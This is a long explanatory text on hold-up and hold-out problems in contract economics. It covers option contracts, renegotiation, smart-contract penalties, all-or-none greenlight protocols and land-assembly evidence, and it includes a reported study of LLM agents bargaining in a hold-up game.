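Suppose the parties can sign a contract at a price of 15 before the seller decides whether to adapt the unit.

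Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer has to pay 15 whatever it receives. The seller saves 8 by leaving the unit as it is, and the buyer would then pay 15 for something worth 10. The buyer foresees this and refuses to sign.

An option contract lets the buyer inspect the unit and then choose whether to buy it at 15. If the buyer declines, there is no sale. The buyer would gain 7 by buying an adapted unit and lose 5 by buying an unadapted one, so the seller has to adapt the unit to make a sale.

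If the option can be renegotiated, the buyer can let it lapse and offer its own price instead. With an adapted unit, the buyer gains 7 by using the option but 21 by letting it lapse and offering a price of 1. The seller is then no better protected than without a contract.

| Contract | Seller's result if it adapts | Seller's result if it doesn't | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7 | 1 | Seller doesn't adapt |
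| Fixed price | 7 | 15 | Buyer refuses to sign |
| Option | 7 | 0 | Seller adapts |
| Renegotiable option | −7 | 1 | Seller doesn't adapt |

The option works only at a price between 10 and 22. At a price below 10, the buyer would buy even an unadapted unit, and a price below 8 wouldn't cover the seller's cost. At a price above 22, the buyer would never buy.

### Who benefits from the investment

Some contracts protect investments even if the parties can renegotiate, while others don't. Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, explain the difference by distinguishing "selfish" investments, which benefit the investor, from "cooperative" ones, such as adapting the unit, which benefit the other party.

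With a selfish investment of the same size, the seller can spend 8 to cut its own production cost from 14 to 2, and the unit is worth 22 to the buyer either way. Without a contract, the buyer would offer just enough to cover the production cost, and the seller would gain nothing from the saving. If a contract gives the seller the right to deliver the unit for 18, the seller earns 18 − 14 = 4 if it doesn't invest and 18 − 2 − 8 = 8 if it does. The buyer can propose a lower price, but the seller can insist on 18, so it keeps the whole saving.

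Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) show that simple option contracts, in which the seller decides whether to deliver, can produce efficient investment and trade if a court can verify delivery. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) identify conditions under which an ordinary fixed-price contract with standard legal remedies for breach can also give efficient incentives.

These contracts work because investing makes the seller's contractual right more valuable. But in the aquarium deal, the right to deliver a unit for 15 would be worth the same to the seller whether or not it had adapted the unit. Hausch and Che find that if the parties to a cooperative investment can't commit not to renegotiate, they would do just as well to sign no contract and bargain after the investment.

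Many investments benefit both sides to some extent. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* studies an investment in an asset that the investor could also keep and use. The investment improves the investor's bargaining position, and option contracts work if this effect outweighs the hold-up effect.

### Options that stay open

Some economists don't accept that renegotiation makes the buyer's option useless. Much depends on when the option ends. In the renegotiable contract above, the buyer gives up its right to buy at 15 before it makes its own offer, which makes the low offer hard for the seller to refuse.

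Suppose instead that the option stays open until after the bargaining. If the buyer offers 1 for an adapted unit, the seller can reject the offer and wait. The buyer will then use the option, because that gains it 7 and leaving gains it nothing. With an unadapted unit, the buyer wouldn't use the option, so the seller would accept 1. The seller now earns 7 by adapting the unit and 1 by not adapting it.

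This reasoning led agent A to ignore agent B's first demand in the processing deal. Lyon and Rasmusen (2001) argue in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments* that an influential pessimistic model assumes one party can extort money by threatening to do something that would hurt both. They show that without that assumption, a simple buyer's option is enough. Lyon (2004) makes a similar case in *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored*.

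Watson and Wignall find that it also matters who completes the trade. In one example, a design firm creates a logo and the client decides whether to use it on the client's website. An option can fully protect the firm, because the client will use the logo only if it is good. In another, an advertising agency designs an advertisement and also decides whether to post it on its own billboard. Paying the agency for posting would reward a bad design as much as a good one, so the agency can expect at most the share of the value it could win by bargaining.

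An open-ended option also has a weakness, because the buyer can keep putting off the purchase and the seller may start to expect a lower price. Watson and Wignall find that in some cases an option with a constant price can lead either to the result the seller wants or to one that protects it much less. A contract whose terms change over time can rule out the second result. *Simple efficient contracts in complex environments* (Evans 2008) combines an option that never expires with a right for the other party to set the terms of trade. That contract works by making several bargaining outcomes possible, so the parties can let the outcome depend on whether the investor invested.

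### What people did

In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested contracts of this kind in a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. In the four treatments below, each pair played the game once, with the same numbers in euros. The buyer's option lapsed if the buyer chose to renegotiate.

| Contract | Pairs in which the seller invested | Rate |
|---|---|---|
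| None | 22 of 53 | 41.5% |
| Fixed price | 15 of 64 | 23.4% |
| Option | 50 of 55 | 90.9% |
| Renegotiable option | 43 of 64 | 67.2% |

The rates count pairs in which someone declined to take part or sign as pairs without investment.

The ordinary option performed best, as theory predicts. But the renegotiable option also raised investment by about 26 percentage points compared with no contract, where theory predicts no increase. With this many pairs, a 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 8 to 43 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

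Many sellers invested even without a contract. They may have trusted buyers to share the gain, or expected buyers to worry that an insulted seller would reject a low offer. Hoppe and Schmitz argue that a general concern for the other person's payoff can't explain why sellers invested more with a renegotiable option than without a contract, because the buyer is equally free to set the price in both cases.

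They suggest that the contract served as a reference point, an idea from later work by Hart and Moore. After signing a contract that includes the figure 15, the seller may feel entitled to 15. A buyer who then offers 1 seems to be going back on the deal, and the seller may reject the offer even at a loss. If buyers expect that reaction, they will offer more, which makes it safer for sellers to invest.

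Other experiments partly support this explanation. In *To Choose or Not to Choose*, Erlei and Reinhold (2012) repeated an earlier test of the idea and also found reference-point effects, but their participants' uncooperative behavior differed substantially from that of the original participants.

### What AI agents did

In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the game with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent's instructions named the company it represented, told it to maximize that company's profit, and gave the full rules. The agents saw each other's moves but not the reasons for them.

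The researchers wrote 96 scenarios covering 32 lines of business, half with the original numbers and half with every amount tripled. They ran each scenario with three pairings of models and five sets of rules, making 1,440 games. Four sets of rules matched those in the human experiment. The fifth had no contract but told the agents that 15 was a commonly quoted but non-binding price, to test whether mentioning the number was enough to change their behaviour.

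Sellers invested in adapting the unit in all 288 games with the ordinary option, and in none of the games with no contract, a fixed price or a renegotiable option. Mentioning a price of 15 had no effect on investment. Every buyer refused to sign the fixed-price contract. One seller with a renegotiable option explained that the buyer would let it lapse and offer about 0 in any case: "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

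No seller adapted the unit without the ordinary option, so these games couldn't show how a buyer would treat a seller that did. Yao and colleagues therefore told separate buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the unit, and asked what they would do. No buyer offered more than 1 for the unit, which was worth 22, or 66 in the tripled scenarios, and none used the renegotiable option. The sellers had judged the buyers correctly, since adapting the unit would have lost them nearly the whole 8.

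A contract that helped people did not help these agents. The buyer agents offered almost nothing despite the written price, and the seller agents accepted. If reference points explain the human result, the agents lacked the reaction that made the contract work for people.

### Did the agents work out the payoffs?

The agents might have behaved this way only because their instructions told them to maximize profit. Yao and colleagues ran another 1,152 games in which half the agents received the same instructions without that sentence. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding, since the question might have prompted a calculation. Sellers still adapted the unit in every game with the ordinary option and in none with the renegotiable option or no contract. But the instructions still gave each agent a job as a company's buyer or seller, and one of the two wordings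 described the payoffs as profit, so the test doesn't show what an agent with broader goals would do.

The agents could also have been repeating a textbook lesson that options protect investment. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that following the lesson would be a mistake. In one scenario, the option price was 10 and the unit was worth 14 to the buyer even without the adaptation. The buyer would buy it anyway, so adapting it would only waste the seller's money. In all 48 such games, the seller left the unit as it was.

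In other scenarios, adapting the unit would win the sale but lose money. In one, the option price was 21 and adapting the unit cost 30. This test was less informative because many agents refused to sign a contract that offered them nothing. Both sides signed in only nine games, all with Opus as the seller, and Opus didn't adapt the unit in any of them.

Another experiment made the buyer the investor and replaced the seller with a simple pricing program. In one scenario, a film studio could spend 0, 15, 30 or 45 on fittings for a motion-capture system, which would then be worth 80, 145, 167.5 or 172.5 to the studio. If the studio sets the price, it can pay the seller 0.5 and keep the rest, so it should spend 30 and gain 137. If the program sets the price based on the fittings already bought, it charges all but 0.5 of the system's value. The studio then can't recover what it spends on fittings,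 so it should spend nothing.

Opus and Sol chose the best investment in all 768 of their decisions. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well when the program set the price, almost always investing nothing, but much worse when they set it themselves. The best possible result there averaged 137. Luna fell short of it by an average of 88.9, mostly because it offered far more than the program needed to sell, and Haiku fell short by 31.8. Telling the models the lowest price the program would accept reduced the shortfall to 37.2 for Luna and 5.1 for Haiku. Weaker models therefore can't be relied on to follow theory as closely as Opus and Sol did.

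### One sale or many

The main results come from only two models. Every game between two agents included Sol, so Opus never played against itself. No agent played against a person, who might have offered a fairer price or rejected an insulting one. The agents also had to take each contract as written, although models can negotiate binding contracts of their own.

Perhaps the most important limit is that the parties never met again. Suppose the aquarium needs a new unit each year, and after each sale there is a chance δ of another. The parties informally agree on a price P for adapted units. If the buyer ever pays almost nothing instead, the seller stops adapting units and sells it only unadapted ones, also for almost nothing. The buyer gains 22 − P a year by keeping the agreement. By breaking it, the buyer gains about 22 once and about 10 in each later sale. It does better to keep the agreement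 if

P ≤ 12δ.

The seller needs at least 8 to cover its costs, so the agreement can work only if δ is at least two-thirds. Even then, the buyer won't pay 15 a year, because it would rather have unadapted units for almost nothing. The seller could support a higher price by refusing to sell anything after a low offer, and it would lose very little by refusing.

Repeated trade can also make written contracts more useful. *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem* finds that a simple fixed-price contract can support more investment when the parties also have an informal agreement, even if that contract would be worthless in a single sale.

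### Using code to prevent renegotiation

For a single sale between agents like these, Yao and colleagues recommend an option that excludes renegotiation, if the parties can commit to that. That commitment is difficult to make with an ordinary contract. Holden and Malani note that American courts don't enforce clauses forbidding all later changes, and often reject penalties larger than the actual loss. The parties can also agree to cancel a penalty that one owes the other, and if they owe it to an outsider, both gain by agreeing not to pay.

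Holden and Malani propose a smart contract that neither the parties nor a court can stop. If a party breaks the rules, the code takes a large penalty from that party's account, sends the money to randomly generated accounts and publishes their keys so that anyone can take the money. If a court orders compensation for the penalized party, the code can increase the penalty by the same amount.

In the aquarium deal, the penalty would apply if the buyer bought the unit at any price other than 15. The buyer gains 21 by buying an adapted unit for 1, but 7 by using the option to buy it at 15, so the penalty would have to exceed 14. The penalty works only if the contract can take that much money from the buyer.

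The proposal is theoretical and has practical gaps. A penalized buyer would know when the code was about to publish the keys, so it could try to take its own money back by paying block producers to process its claim first. Destroying the money would be safer. For the response to court-ordered compensation to work, the code must also receive notice of the judgment and still hold enough of the buyer's money. Both authors consulted for a blockchain startup when they wrote the paper, and Malani advised a distributed-computing company, though they state that neither role bears on the question.

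Holden and Malani prefer controlling renegotiation to banning it, if the parties know enough to design the rules. Their example uses invented numbers for Apple, which buys glass for its phones, and the glass maker Corning. Each can invest $5. Apple's investment raises the value of the glass to Apple from $32 to $40, and Corning's cuts its production cost from $16 to $10. If they later split the gains equally, Apple gets back only $4 and Corning only $3, so neither invests.

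Under a design by Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, Apple makes one final offer. Corning can accept it or demand a default trade, in which it receives $23⅓ and must deliver the glass with probability 5/6. The default trade is worth 23⅓ − (5/6) × 16 = $10 to Corning if it doesn't invest, and 23⅓ − (5/6) × 10 = $15 if it does. Corning therefore just recovers the $5 it invested, and a slight change in the terms would make investing profitable for it. Apple keeps the rest of the gain, including the full $8 from its own investment, so it invests too. The smart contract penalizes Apple if it makes a second offer or refuses the default trade.

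However, both investments in this example are selfish. A default trade like Corning's would not help the aquarium's supplier, because adapting the unit wouldn't make that trade more valuable to the supplier.

### Making the buyer reveal the value

Another design discussed by Holden and Malani, which they credit to Moore and Repullo, can deal with cooperative investments. It gives the parties a reason to reveal what a court can't observe. In the aquarium deal, a version of it could work like this:

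1. The buyer states that the unit is worth either 22 or 10. It pays 15 if it says 22, and 1 if it says 10 and the seller doesn't object.
2. If the seller challenges a statement of 10, the buyer pays a fine of 30 to an outsider and gets the chance to buy the unit for 8.
3. If the buyer accepts, the outsider passes the 30 on to the seller.
4. If the buyer declines, the seller also pays the outsider 30. The parties then bargain over the unit and split its value equally.

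A buyer with an adapted unit would accept the price of 8, because it would gain 14 by accepting and only 11 by bargaining. A buyer with an unadapted unit would decline, because it would gain 2 by accepting and 5 by bargaining. The seller therefore profits from a challenge if the buyer lied and loses money otherwise. A buyer that lied about an adapted unit would end up with 14 − 30 = −16, compared with 7 if it told the truth. The price is now 15 for an adapted unit and 1 for an unadapted one, so the seller adapts the unit.

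As with the option, this design works only if the parties can't cancel the fines, and the smart contract is meant to prevent that. Holden and Malani report a proof by Aghion and colleagues that telling the truth can stop being an equilibrium if the parties disagree even slightly about the value. In laboratory tests, such designs performed worse as the parties' information differed more.

### Getting around the code

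A contract that bans renegotiation can still fail if the parties make a second deal outside it. Holden and Malani give the example of a company that follows the original contract exactly but demands a discount on something else. The aquarium could pay 15 for the unit and demand 14 back through an unrelated sale.

The seller could ignore this demand if nothing backed it, because the buyer still gains 7 by using the option. But suppose the buyer puts 8 into a separate smart contract that destroys the money if the buyer uses the option before receiving a refund of 14. Using the option without the refund would now leave the buyer with 7 − 8 = −1, so its threat to walk away is credible. A seller that has adapted the unit loses 7 if it pays the refund and 8 if it refuses, so it pays. A seller that foresees this won't adapt the unit.

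Landis and Schwartzbach warn about this kind of side contract. Yao and colleagues' agents couldn't make one, so their 100% investment rate doesn't show that the option would still work if they could. The seller could protect itself by first committing never to pay a refund, but then the outcome would again depend on who committed first.

Holden and Malani suggest letting the smart contract monitor the parties' bank accounts and messages, and penalize them for any second trade. But this would also punish honest trades. Penalizing only a second sale at a lower price could still punish a supplier whose costs had really fallen. The contract also couldn't detect a conversation in person, or a payment from an account it can't see. If an outsider had to approve every change, the outsider could hold out for a share of the gain.

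### The cost of rigid terms

Some changes to a contract are reasonable, and it can be hard to tell which. Holden and Malani discuss a case from the early 1900s in which a canning company hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each for the season, plus two cents a salmon. Once the company had taken them to Alaska, they refused to fish for less than $100. The company agreed but later disputed the increase. One court enforced the new wage as a change the company had accepted, but an appeals court overturned that decision. Later research found evidence on both sides. The fishermen may have honestly believed that the company's nets were inadequate, and the company did not depend entirely on them, since it could also get fish from local Native American tribes. But the fishermen seem to have discovered on arrival that others were earning twice their wage, which points to hold-up. A program that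 banned all changes would have kept the wage at $50 whether or not the fishermen's demand was reasonable.

The parties should therefore ban renegotiation only if they expect hold-up to cost more than inflexibility, as Holden and Malani advise. In the aquarium deal, suppose there is a chance r that the buyer's needs change after the seller has adapted the unit, leaving it worth only 14. The buyer won't pay 15 and the code allows no other price, so nobody uses the unit. The parties' average total gain is

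22(1 − r) − 8 = 14 − 22r.

Without a contract, they would trade an unadapted unit and gain 10, assuming its value doesn't change. The rigid option is therefore better only if r is below 4/22, or about 18%.

Code can also make small mistakes expensive. In Holden and Malani's example, Apple accidentally emails a draft of its final offer. The contract can't let Apple withdraw the draft, because Apple could then call any rejected offer a mistake and make another.

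A lower option price can make the contract less wasteful without allowing renegotiation. At a price of 12, the aquarium would still buy a unit worth 14, and the seller would still gain 4 by adapting it. But the price has to stay above 10, or the aquarium would buy an unadapted unit too. If the adapted unit's value fell to 9, the aquarium wouldn't buy it at any price that gave the seller a reason to adapt it.

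## Hold-out: deals that need everyone's consent

The aquarium could hold up its supplier because the supplier had already spent money on the unit. A party can hold out even if nobody has spent anything yet, as long as the deal can't go ahead without its consent. Hold-out can prevent a profitable deal even when everyone knows all the costs and every bargain splits the gain equally.

### One project, two suppliers

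Suppose a market forecast is worth 100 coins to a buyer. The buyer needs data from B and processing time from C, and each supplier would spend 20 coins to provide its part. Neither part is useful alone. The project would create a gain of 100 − 40 = 60 coins.

The buyer deals with B first and can't get its money back afterwards. Then it deals with C. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, analyse the same situation for a developer who buys plots of land one at a time. They solve it by backward induction:

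1. When the buyer meets C, the payment to B is gone whether or not they agree. C's input costs 20 and would complete a project worth 100, so they have 80 to split. C's price is 60.
2. When the buyer meets B, both can foresee C's price. The project is now worth 100 − 60 = 40 to the buyer, and B's input costs 20, so they have 20 to split. B's price is 30.

The buyer and B each gain 10 coins, and C gains 40. If the three had bargained together and split the gain equally, each would have gained 20. C contributes no more than B, but by the time C bargains, the buyer stands to lose 30 coins if the project fails. The buyer's exposure is then 10 − (−30) = 40.

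Now suppose each input costs 35 coins. C's price would be 67.5, which leaves only 32.5 for B's input, 2.5 less than it costs. The buyer foresees this and never starts, although the project would have produced a net gain of 30 coins.

With two suppliers, the project goes ahead only if its value is at least three times the cost of one input. With n suppliers, the multiple is 2ⁿ − 1, as long as an unfinished project is worthless.

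| Suppliers | Highest cost per input at which a 100-coin project goes ahead | Total cost at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.1 |

A project with five suppliers would therefore fail even if its inputs cost only 20 coins in total.

### Where the last supplier's power comes from

C's advantage over B comes from the payment the buyer can't recover. Miceli and Segerson show that this advantage disappears if the buyer can cancel the first purchase, or buys only an option on each input until it has them all. Both prices are then 40, and each party gains 20. If each seller's cost is 35, both prices are 45 and each party gains 10, so the project goes ahead.

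The right to cancel shifts the risk to B, which may turn away other customers and then lose the sale. B may therefore ask for a cancellation fee. But the buyer would lose that fee if C refused, which gives C back some of its bargaining power.

| What the buyer loses if C refuses | B's price | C's price | B's gain | C's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
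| A fee of 10 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| B's whole price | 30 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

C's power also depends on the rule that both suppliers must take part. If another supplier could replace C, the buyer could reject a price of 60.

The outcome also depends on the suppliers bargaining separately. If B and C were one company, it would split the gain of 60 equally with the buyer and get 30. As separate companies, they get 50 in total, so they have no reason to merge. If their costs were 35 each, they would get nothing separately and 15 in total by merging.

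Cancellation rights don't solve the hold-up problem described in the previous section. Suppose that before dealing with either supplier, the buyer could spend 10 coins on preparation that would raise the forecast's value by 25 coins. In Miceli and Segerson's model, a buyer with two suppliers keeps a quarter of any added value if it has no right to cancel, and a third if it does. Here that is 6.25 or about 8.3 coins, both less than the 10 spent, so the buyer does better to skip the preparation.

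### Honest refusal and free-riding

A supplier that refuses 40 coins may have costs of 50. Miceli and Segerson note that the legal scholar Steven Shavell calls such people "honest holdouts", because they aren't asking for more than their true valuation. If C's costs were 85, the inputs would cost 105 in total and its refusal would prevent a waste of money. Swope, Schmitt and colleagues model the same distinction in *A Behavioral Model of Multilateral Bargaining and Holdout*, where some people respond strategically and others accept any offer above a fixed minimum.

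A buyer can't tell from a refusal alone which kind it is. The American Economic Association describes a homeowner who wouldn't sell, so the developers redrew their plans and built a shopping mall on three sides of her house. She may have wanted a higher price or just wanted to stay. The timing of a demand can be better evidence. An honest supplier's minimum price doesn't depend on what the buyer has paid others, whereas C's price in the example rises from 40 to 60 once the buyer has paid B. A buyer can therefore get some of this evidence by asking every supplier for a price before paying any of them.

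A party can free-ride only if the deal can succeed without it. Suppose a wind farm needs any two of three neighbouring plots. Each owner who sells gains 10 coins, but an owner who keeps its plot while the other two sell gains 16, because the new access road makes the plot more valuable. Each owner would therefore like the other two to sell, but if two of them wait, the project fails. Neither is bargaining for a higher price, so offering more to the last seller might not help. It would give everyone another reason to wait.

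### Evidence from land assembly

Most of the evidence on hold-out comes from land purchases, where a developer often needs several adjoining plots. In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (2009), Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues ran a laboratory game in which a deal needed agreement from several people. They varied the bargaining rules, the number of bargaining periods and the cost of delay across six treatments. Hold-out was common under all the rules and was profitable on average.

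Participants made tougher opening demands when they had several periods to bargain, and milder ones when delay cost them money. Nearly all the deals eventually went through in the treatments with several periods, so those treatments were more efficient overall than the single-period ones. Hold-out may therefore do more damage in a protocol that allows one round of offers before the timeout than in one that lets the parties try again. In experiments that vary the number of sellers, the buyer earns less when it faces more of them, as the theory predicts.

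The prediction about order has less experimental support. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-Assembly Problem* tested deals between one buyer and two sellers. When purchases are binding, theory predicts an advantage for the second seller, as in the forecast example. In the laboratory, any advantage under binding contracts went to the first seller.

The theory in that experiment predicts that the first seller does better when contracts are contingent, meaning that they take effect only if the buyer gets both plots. The forecast example shows how this can happen. Each extra coin promised to B leaves one coin less for the buyer and C to split, so it costs the buyer only half a coin and the buyer has less reason to resist B's demands. If B and the buyer choose the price that maximizes the product of their gains, as in a standard model of bargaining, B gets 50 coins and C gets 35. If each bargain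 instead splits the gains equally, both suppliers get 40.

People's dislike of lopsided offers might explain why the second seller didn't do better, but AI agents may not share that dislike. The agents that Yao and colleagues tested followed backward induction where people had not, so the theoretical prices of 30 and 60 may predict such agents' behavior better than the laboratory results do.

*Holdout* (Collins and Isaac, 2012) found that hold-out reliably produced large inefficiencies and lost opportunities for trade. One buyer had up to 12 minutes to make offers to four sellers and exchange messages with them. Under contingent contracts, no sale became final unless all four sold. The online appendix reports that these contracts had no statistically detectable effect on the buyer's surplus. The coded messages came from only six sessions, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.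 Contingent contracts can also help deals go through without raising the buyer's surplus, if the sellers keep the benefit.

In their messages, sellers discussed joint strategy more often when contracts were contingent, and most of these joint-strategy messages were about the order in which they would commit, particularly who would sell last. Buyers also earned less when information was public. Miceli and Segerson point out that developers often buy through secret agents for this reason. But a buyer whose coins are in a public escrow contract can't easily hide its plans.

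Actual land sales also suggest that assembly is expensive. Brooks and Lutz (2016), in *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City*, reasoned that without obstacles such as hold-out, land sold for assembly should cost no more than land sold for other uses. They followed each of the 2.2 million parcels in Los Angeles County for eleven years and found that land sold for assembly carried a premium of 15 to 40%. Their early draft put the premium at 50 to 65%, so the estimate depends considerably on the method.

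The premium is an imperfect measure of hold-out. Some of it may compensate owners who valued their homes above the market price. It also covers only completed assemblies, because projects that hold-out prevented have no sale prices.

Even so, the size of the premium fits one part of the theory. If a single plot were worthless to the developer, Miceli and Segerson's model would imply an average premium of at least 50% over the owners' minimum prices, because projects with lower premiums would never start. In the same model, every worthwhile project goes ahead if a single plot is worth as much to the developer as to its owner. A developer can usually resell a plot, so less of its money is at risk, but the buyer of B's data might have nobody to resell it to.

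### Contracts that bind only together

An option lets the buyer leave, but the suppliers may also want protection if somebody else drops out. Duffie and Wang (2026), in *Smart Contracting in Network Markets*, propose a protocol that makes every contract depend on all the others. Pairs of firms negotiate their own terms, and a firm that accepts the terms proposed to it gives them a "greenlight". A smart contract makes all the terms binding only once every firm has given its greenlight.

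Suppose the proposed terms are 40 coins each for B and C. B gives its greenlight, but C waits and asks for 60. Under the original rules, the buyer had already paid B and would have lost that money by refusing. Now it has paid nothing. If it accepted C's demand, it would gain 100 − 40 − 60 = 0, the same as if the deal failed, so it has no reason to agree. C would lose its gain of 20 if the deal failed. B's greenlight leaves the buyer's exposure to C at 20, its gain from the proposed terms.

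Duffie and Wang find that the firms immediately agree on socially efficient contracts, which create the largest total gain. This holds in any perfect Bayesian equilibrium with Markov strategies. In such an equilibrium, each firm does what is best for it at every point, given beliefs that fit how the others behave, and its choices depend only on the current state of the negotiation. Besides land assembly, the protocol could be used for trading outside exchanges and for purchases that need a lender's approval.

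An earlier version, Duffie and Wang (2025), covers networks without loops, such as a chain of firms or one firm that deals with several others. Under mild technical conditions, the only outcome gives every firm an equal gain. The forecast project is a network of this kind, with the buyer in the middle, so each party would gain 20 coins, or 10 if the inputs cost 35.

Other bargaining rules can fail in the same network. In Lee (2018), *Multilateral Bargaining in Networks*, players can bargain only with their neighbours. An efficient equilibrium always exists if everyone is linked to everyone else or the links form a circle. But in a chain of three patient players, the middle one demands too much and the others delay making offers.

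The assumption of complete information, that every firm knows the others' costs and values, matters a great deal. Suppose C's cost is equally likely to be 20 or 55, and only C knows which. The project is worthwhile in both cases. If the buyer makes one final offer to C, an offer of 55 would always be accepted and would leave 100 − 20 − 55 = 25 coins for the buyer and B to share. An offer just above 20 would leave them about 60, but C would accept it only half the time, for an average of 30. The buyer therefore makes the low offer, and half the time a worthwhile project fails. An all-or-none contract doesn't help, because a supplier with costs of 55 would lose money by accepting the low offer.

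*Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* describes this limit more generally: no mechanism can fix hold-out if everyone is free to stay out and nobody puts in outside money. It explores face-to-face conversation as a way around the problem, because people seem reluctant to lie to someone they can identify. A software agent instructed to maximize profit may not have this reluctance.

If new information can arrive, C could also delay its greenlight in case a better customer turns up, as the buyer in the travel booking did with its vote. C has nothing to wait for if costs and values are fixed and everyone knows them.

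The restriction to Markov strategies also excludes some forms of hold-out. When three or more patient parties must all agree, they can often sustain delay or a very unequal split by rewarding one another for rejecting offers. These strategies depend on the history of the negotiation, so agents that keep records of past offers could use them. The efficiency result doesn't cover that case.

### When pairs sign in private

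In *Contractual Chains*, Watson (2024) asks what separate contracts can achieve if no contract may depend on whether another exists. Pairs of parties sign contracts privately, and then everyone chooses what to do. A contract can make payments depend on outsiders' actions, but each party sees only the messages and contracts in its own relationships. Watson looks for a set of rules for exchanging messages and forming contracts (a "contracting institution") that leads to the largest total gain.

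In some settings, no such institution exists. In the paper's supplement, Watson (2024) gives the example of a manager and two workers. Each worker's hard work is worth 5 to the manager and costs that worker 3. A court can verify only whether both worked hard. The manager could promise each worker a bonus of 4 if both do, which would leave the manager with 10 − 8 = 2.

But the manager can do better by secretly refusing to sign with the second worker. The first worker doesn't know this and still works hard. The second doesn't work hard, so the manager owes no bonus. It collects 5 from the first worker's effort and pays nothing, which makes it 3 better off.

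Different bonuses or further rounds of negotiation can't solve this. A worker won't work hard for a bonus below 3 coins, so by dropping one worker the manager saves at least 3 coins and loses at most the 2 coins of gain that worker's effort would have created. Watson proves that under any contracting institution, the probability that both work hard in equilibrium is zero.

A greenlight rule would remove the manager's opportunity. If the manager refused to sign with the second worker, the first worker's contract wouldn't take effect either, and the first worker would know not to work. Both workers could still shirk because each expected the other to, so the rule would make the good outcome possible but wouldn't guarantee it.

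Watson's second negative result concerns groups with no contractual link between them. Two technology firms could benefit if both their suppliers made specialized parts, but each firm can contract only with its own supplier. Each firm and its supplier do better by keeping ordinary parts, whatever the other pair does, and they cannot influence the other pair's choice. Getting both pairs to switch to specialized parts therefore requires some link between them.

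If the two firms can contract with each other, the result depends on timing. In Watson's example, a simple two-round procedure has the parties make offers and then accept or decline them. Either supplier could secretly decline at the last moment and get 9, because the others would go ahead without knowing. Each technology firm can get at least 2 by refusing to contract. Keeping all four in the deal would therefore take at least 9 + 9 + 2 + 2 = 22, but the best outcome is worth only 16 in total. A similar problem remains if each pair has a fixed final date for signing, and the efficient outcome can then occur with a probability of at most 6/7.

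In the main theorem, Watson nevertheless proves that an institution with an efficient equilibrium exists if contracts link all the parties, directly or through others, and a court can verify everyone's actions. The institution in the proof uses 2n − 2 rounds of messages for n parties, or six rounds for four. Early contracts contain penalties that a party owes if others on its side of the network fail to do their part. If one party cancels, its partner expects to owe those penalties and cancels its own contracts. The cancellations would then spread, and because no party wants to start this, none cancels.

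| | Duffie and Wang | Watson |
|---|---|---|
| Can a contract depend on other contracts? | Yes, each binds only if all do | No |
| What a party learns about the others' contracts | If its own contract binds, so do the rest | Only what its own partners' messages suggest |
| Result | Every equilibrium with Markov strategies is efficient | An efficient equilibrium exists if contracts link everyone and all actions are verifiable, but inefficient ones may exist too |

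The difference lies mainly in whether one contract can respond to another. Both models assume that the parties know one another's payoffs, so that assumption doesn't explain it. A smart contract can easily respond to others on the same blockchain. Firms that keep their contracts private, or use systems that can't read each other, are closer to Watson's setting. *Efficient Contracting in Network Financial Markets* also gives conditions under which bargaining in pairs is efficient, and its contracts are contingent too.

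### Reducing the power of a veto

An all-or-none contract prevents C from exploiting the buyer's payment to B, but C can still veto the deal. C can also bind itself with a side contract, as agent B did in the processing deal. If that contract destroys 60 of C's coins when C accepts less than 79 for its input, the buyer and B can either share 1 coin or get nothing. If B signs a similar contract before learning of C's, the two demands total 158 coins and the deal fails. The greenlight protocol doesn't prevent either side contract, because both suppliers commit outside the protocol.

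If a project can proceed without one of the parties, a threshold below unanimity removes each party's veto. The wind farm needs only two of its three plots, so no single owner can block it. The free-riding problem remains. An owner that expects both others to refuse gains nothing by agreeing, so all three may refuse.

A refund bonus can break this deadlock. Suppose the developer promises 3 coins to any owner who agrees to sell if too few others do. An owner who expects the others to refuse now gains 3 coins by agreeing, so it agrees. The bonus must be less than the 10 coins a seller gains from a successful project, or owners might prefer the project to fail. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested such bonuses in a laboratory experiment, reported in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026). By the second half of the sessions, sales were 35% higher with the bonus, and projects reached their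 threshold nearly twice as often.

The owners in that experiment could only accept or reject an offer. If C can bargain over its price and the project can't proceed without C, a bonus promised to B works like the cancellation fee. A bonus of 10 coins for B would raise C's price from 40 to 46.7.

Governments sometimes remove the veto by forcing owners to sell. Miceli and Segerson compare this power to an option that the government can use if the land will serve the public and the owner receives just compensation. Agents could similarly agree in advance that a majority can buy out the rest at a set price. But this rule would override honest refusals as well as strategic ones. For example, a supplier with costs of 55 coins would lose 15 if forced to sell at 40.

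Substitute suppliers avoid that risk, because nobody has to sell at a loss. Suppose D can do C's job at a cost of 30. Then C can't charge more than 30, even after the buyer has paid B. The buyer and B have 100 − 30 − 20 = 50 to split, so each gains 25, and C gains 10. With the higher costs of 35, a substitute that can do the job for 45 would save the project.

D has to remain available after the buyer has paid B. The order of the purchases also matters. If the buyer pays C 30 first, B becomes the last supplier and has no competitor, so B charges 60 and the buyer gains 10 instead of 25. A buyer that can't make its purchases contingent should therefore deal first with the supplier it can't replace.

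## Escrow and binding contracts between AI agents

In the forecast project, C could hold out because the buyer couldn't get C's input elsewhere. Escrow standards for AI agents deliberately create a similar veto for an appointed judge of the work, since the provider isn't paid until the judge approves.

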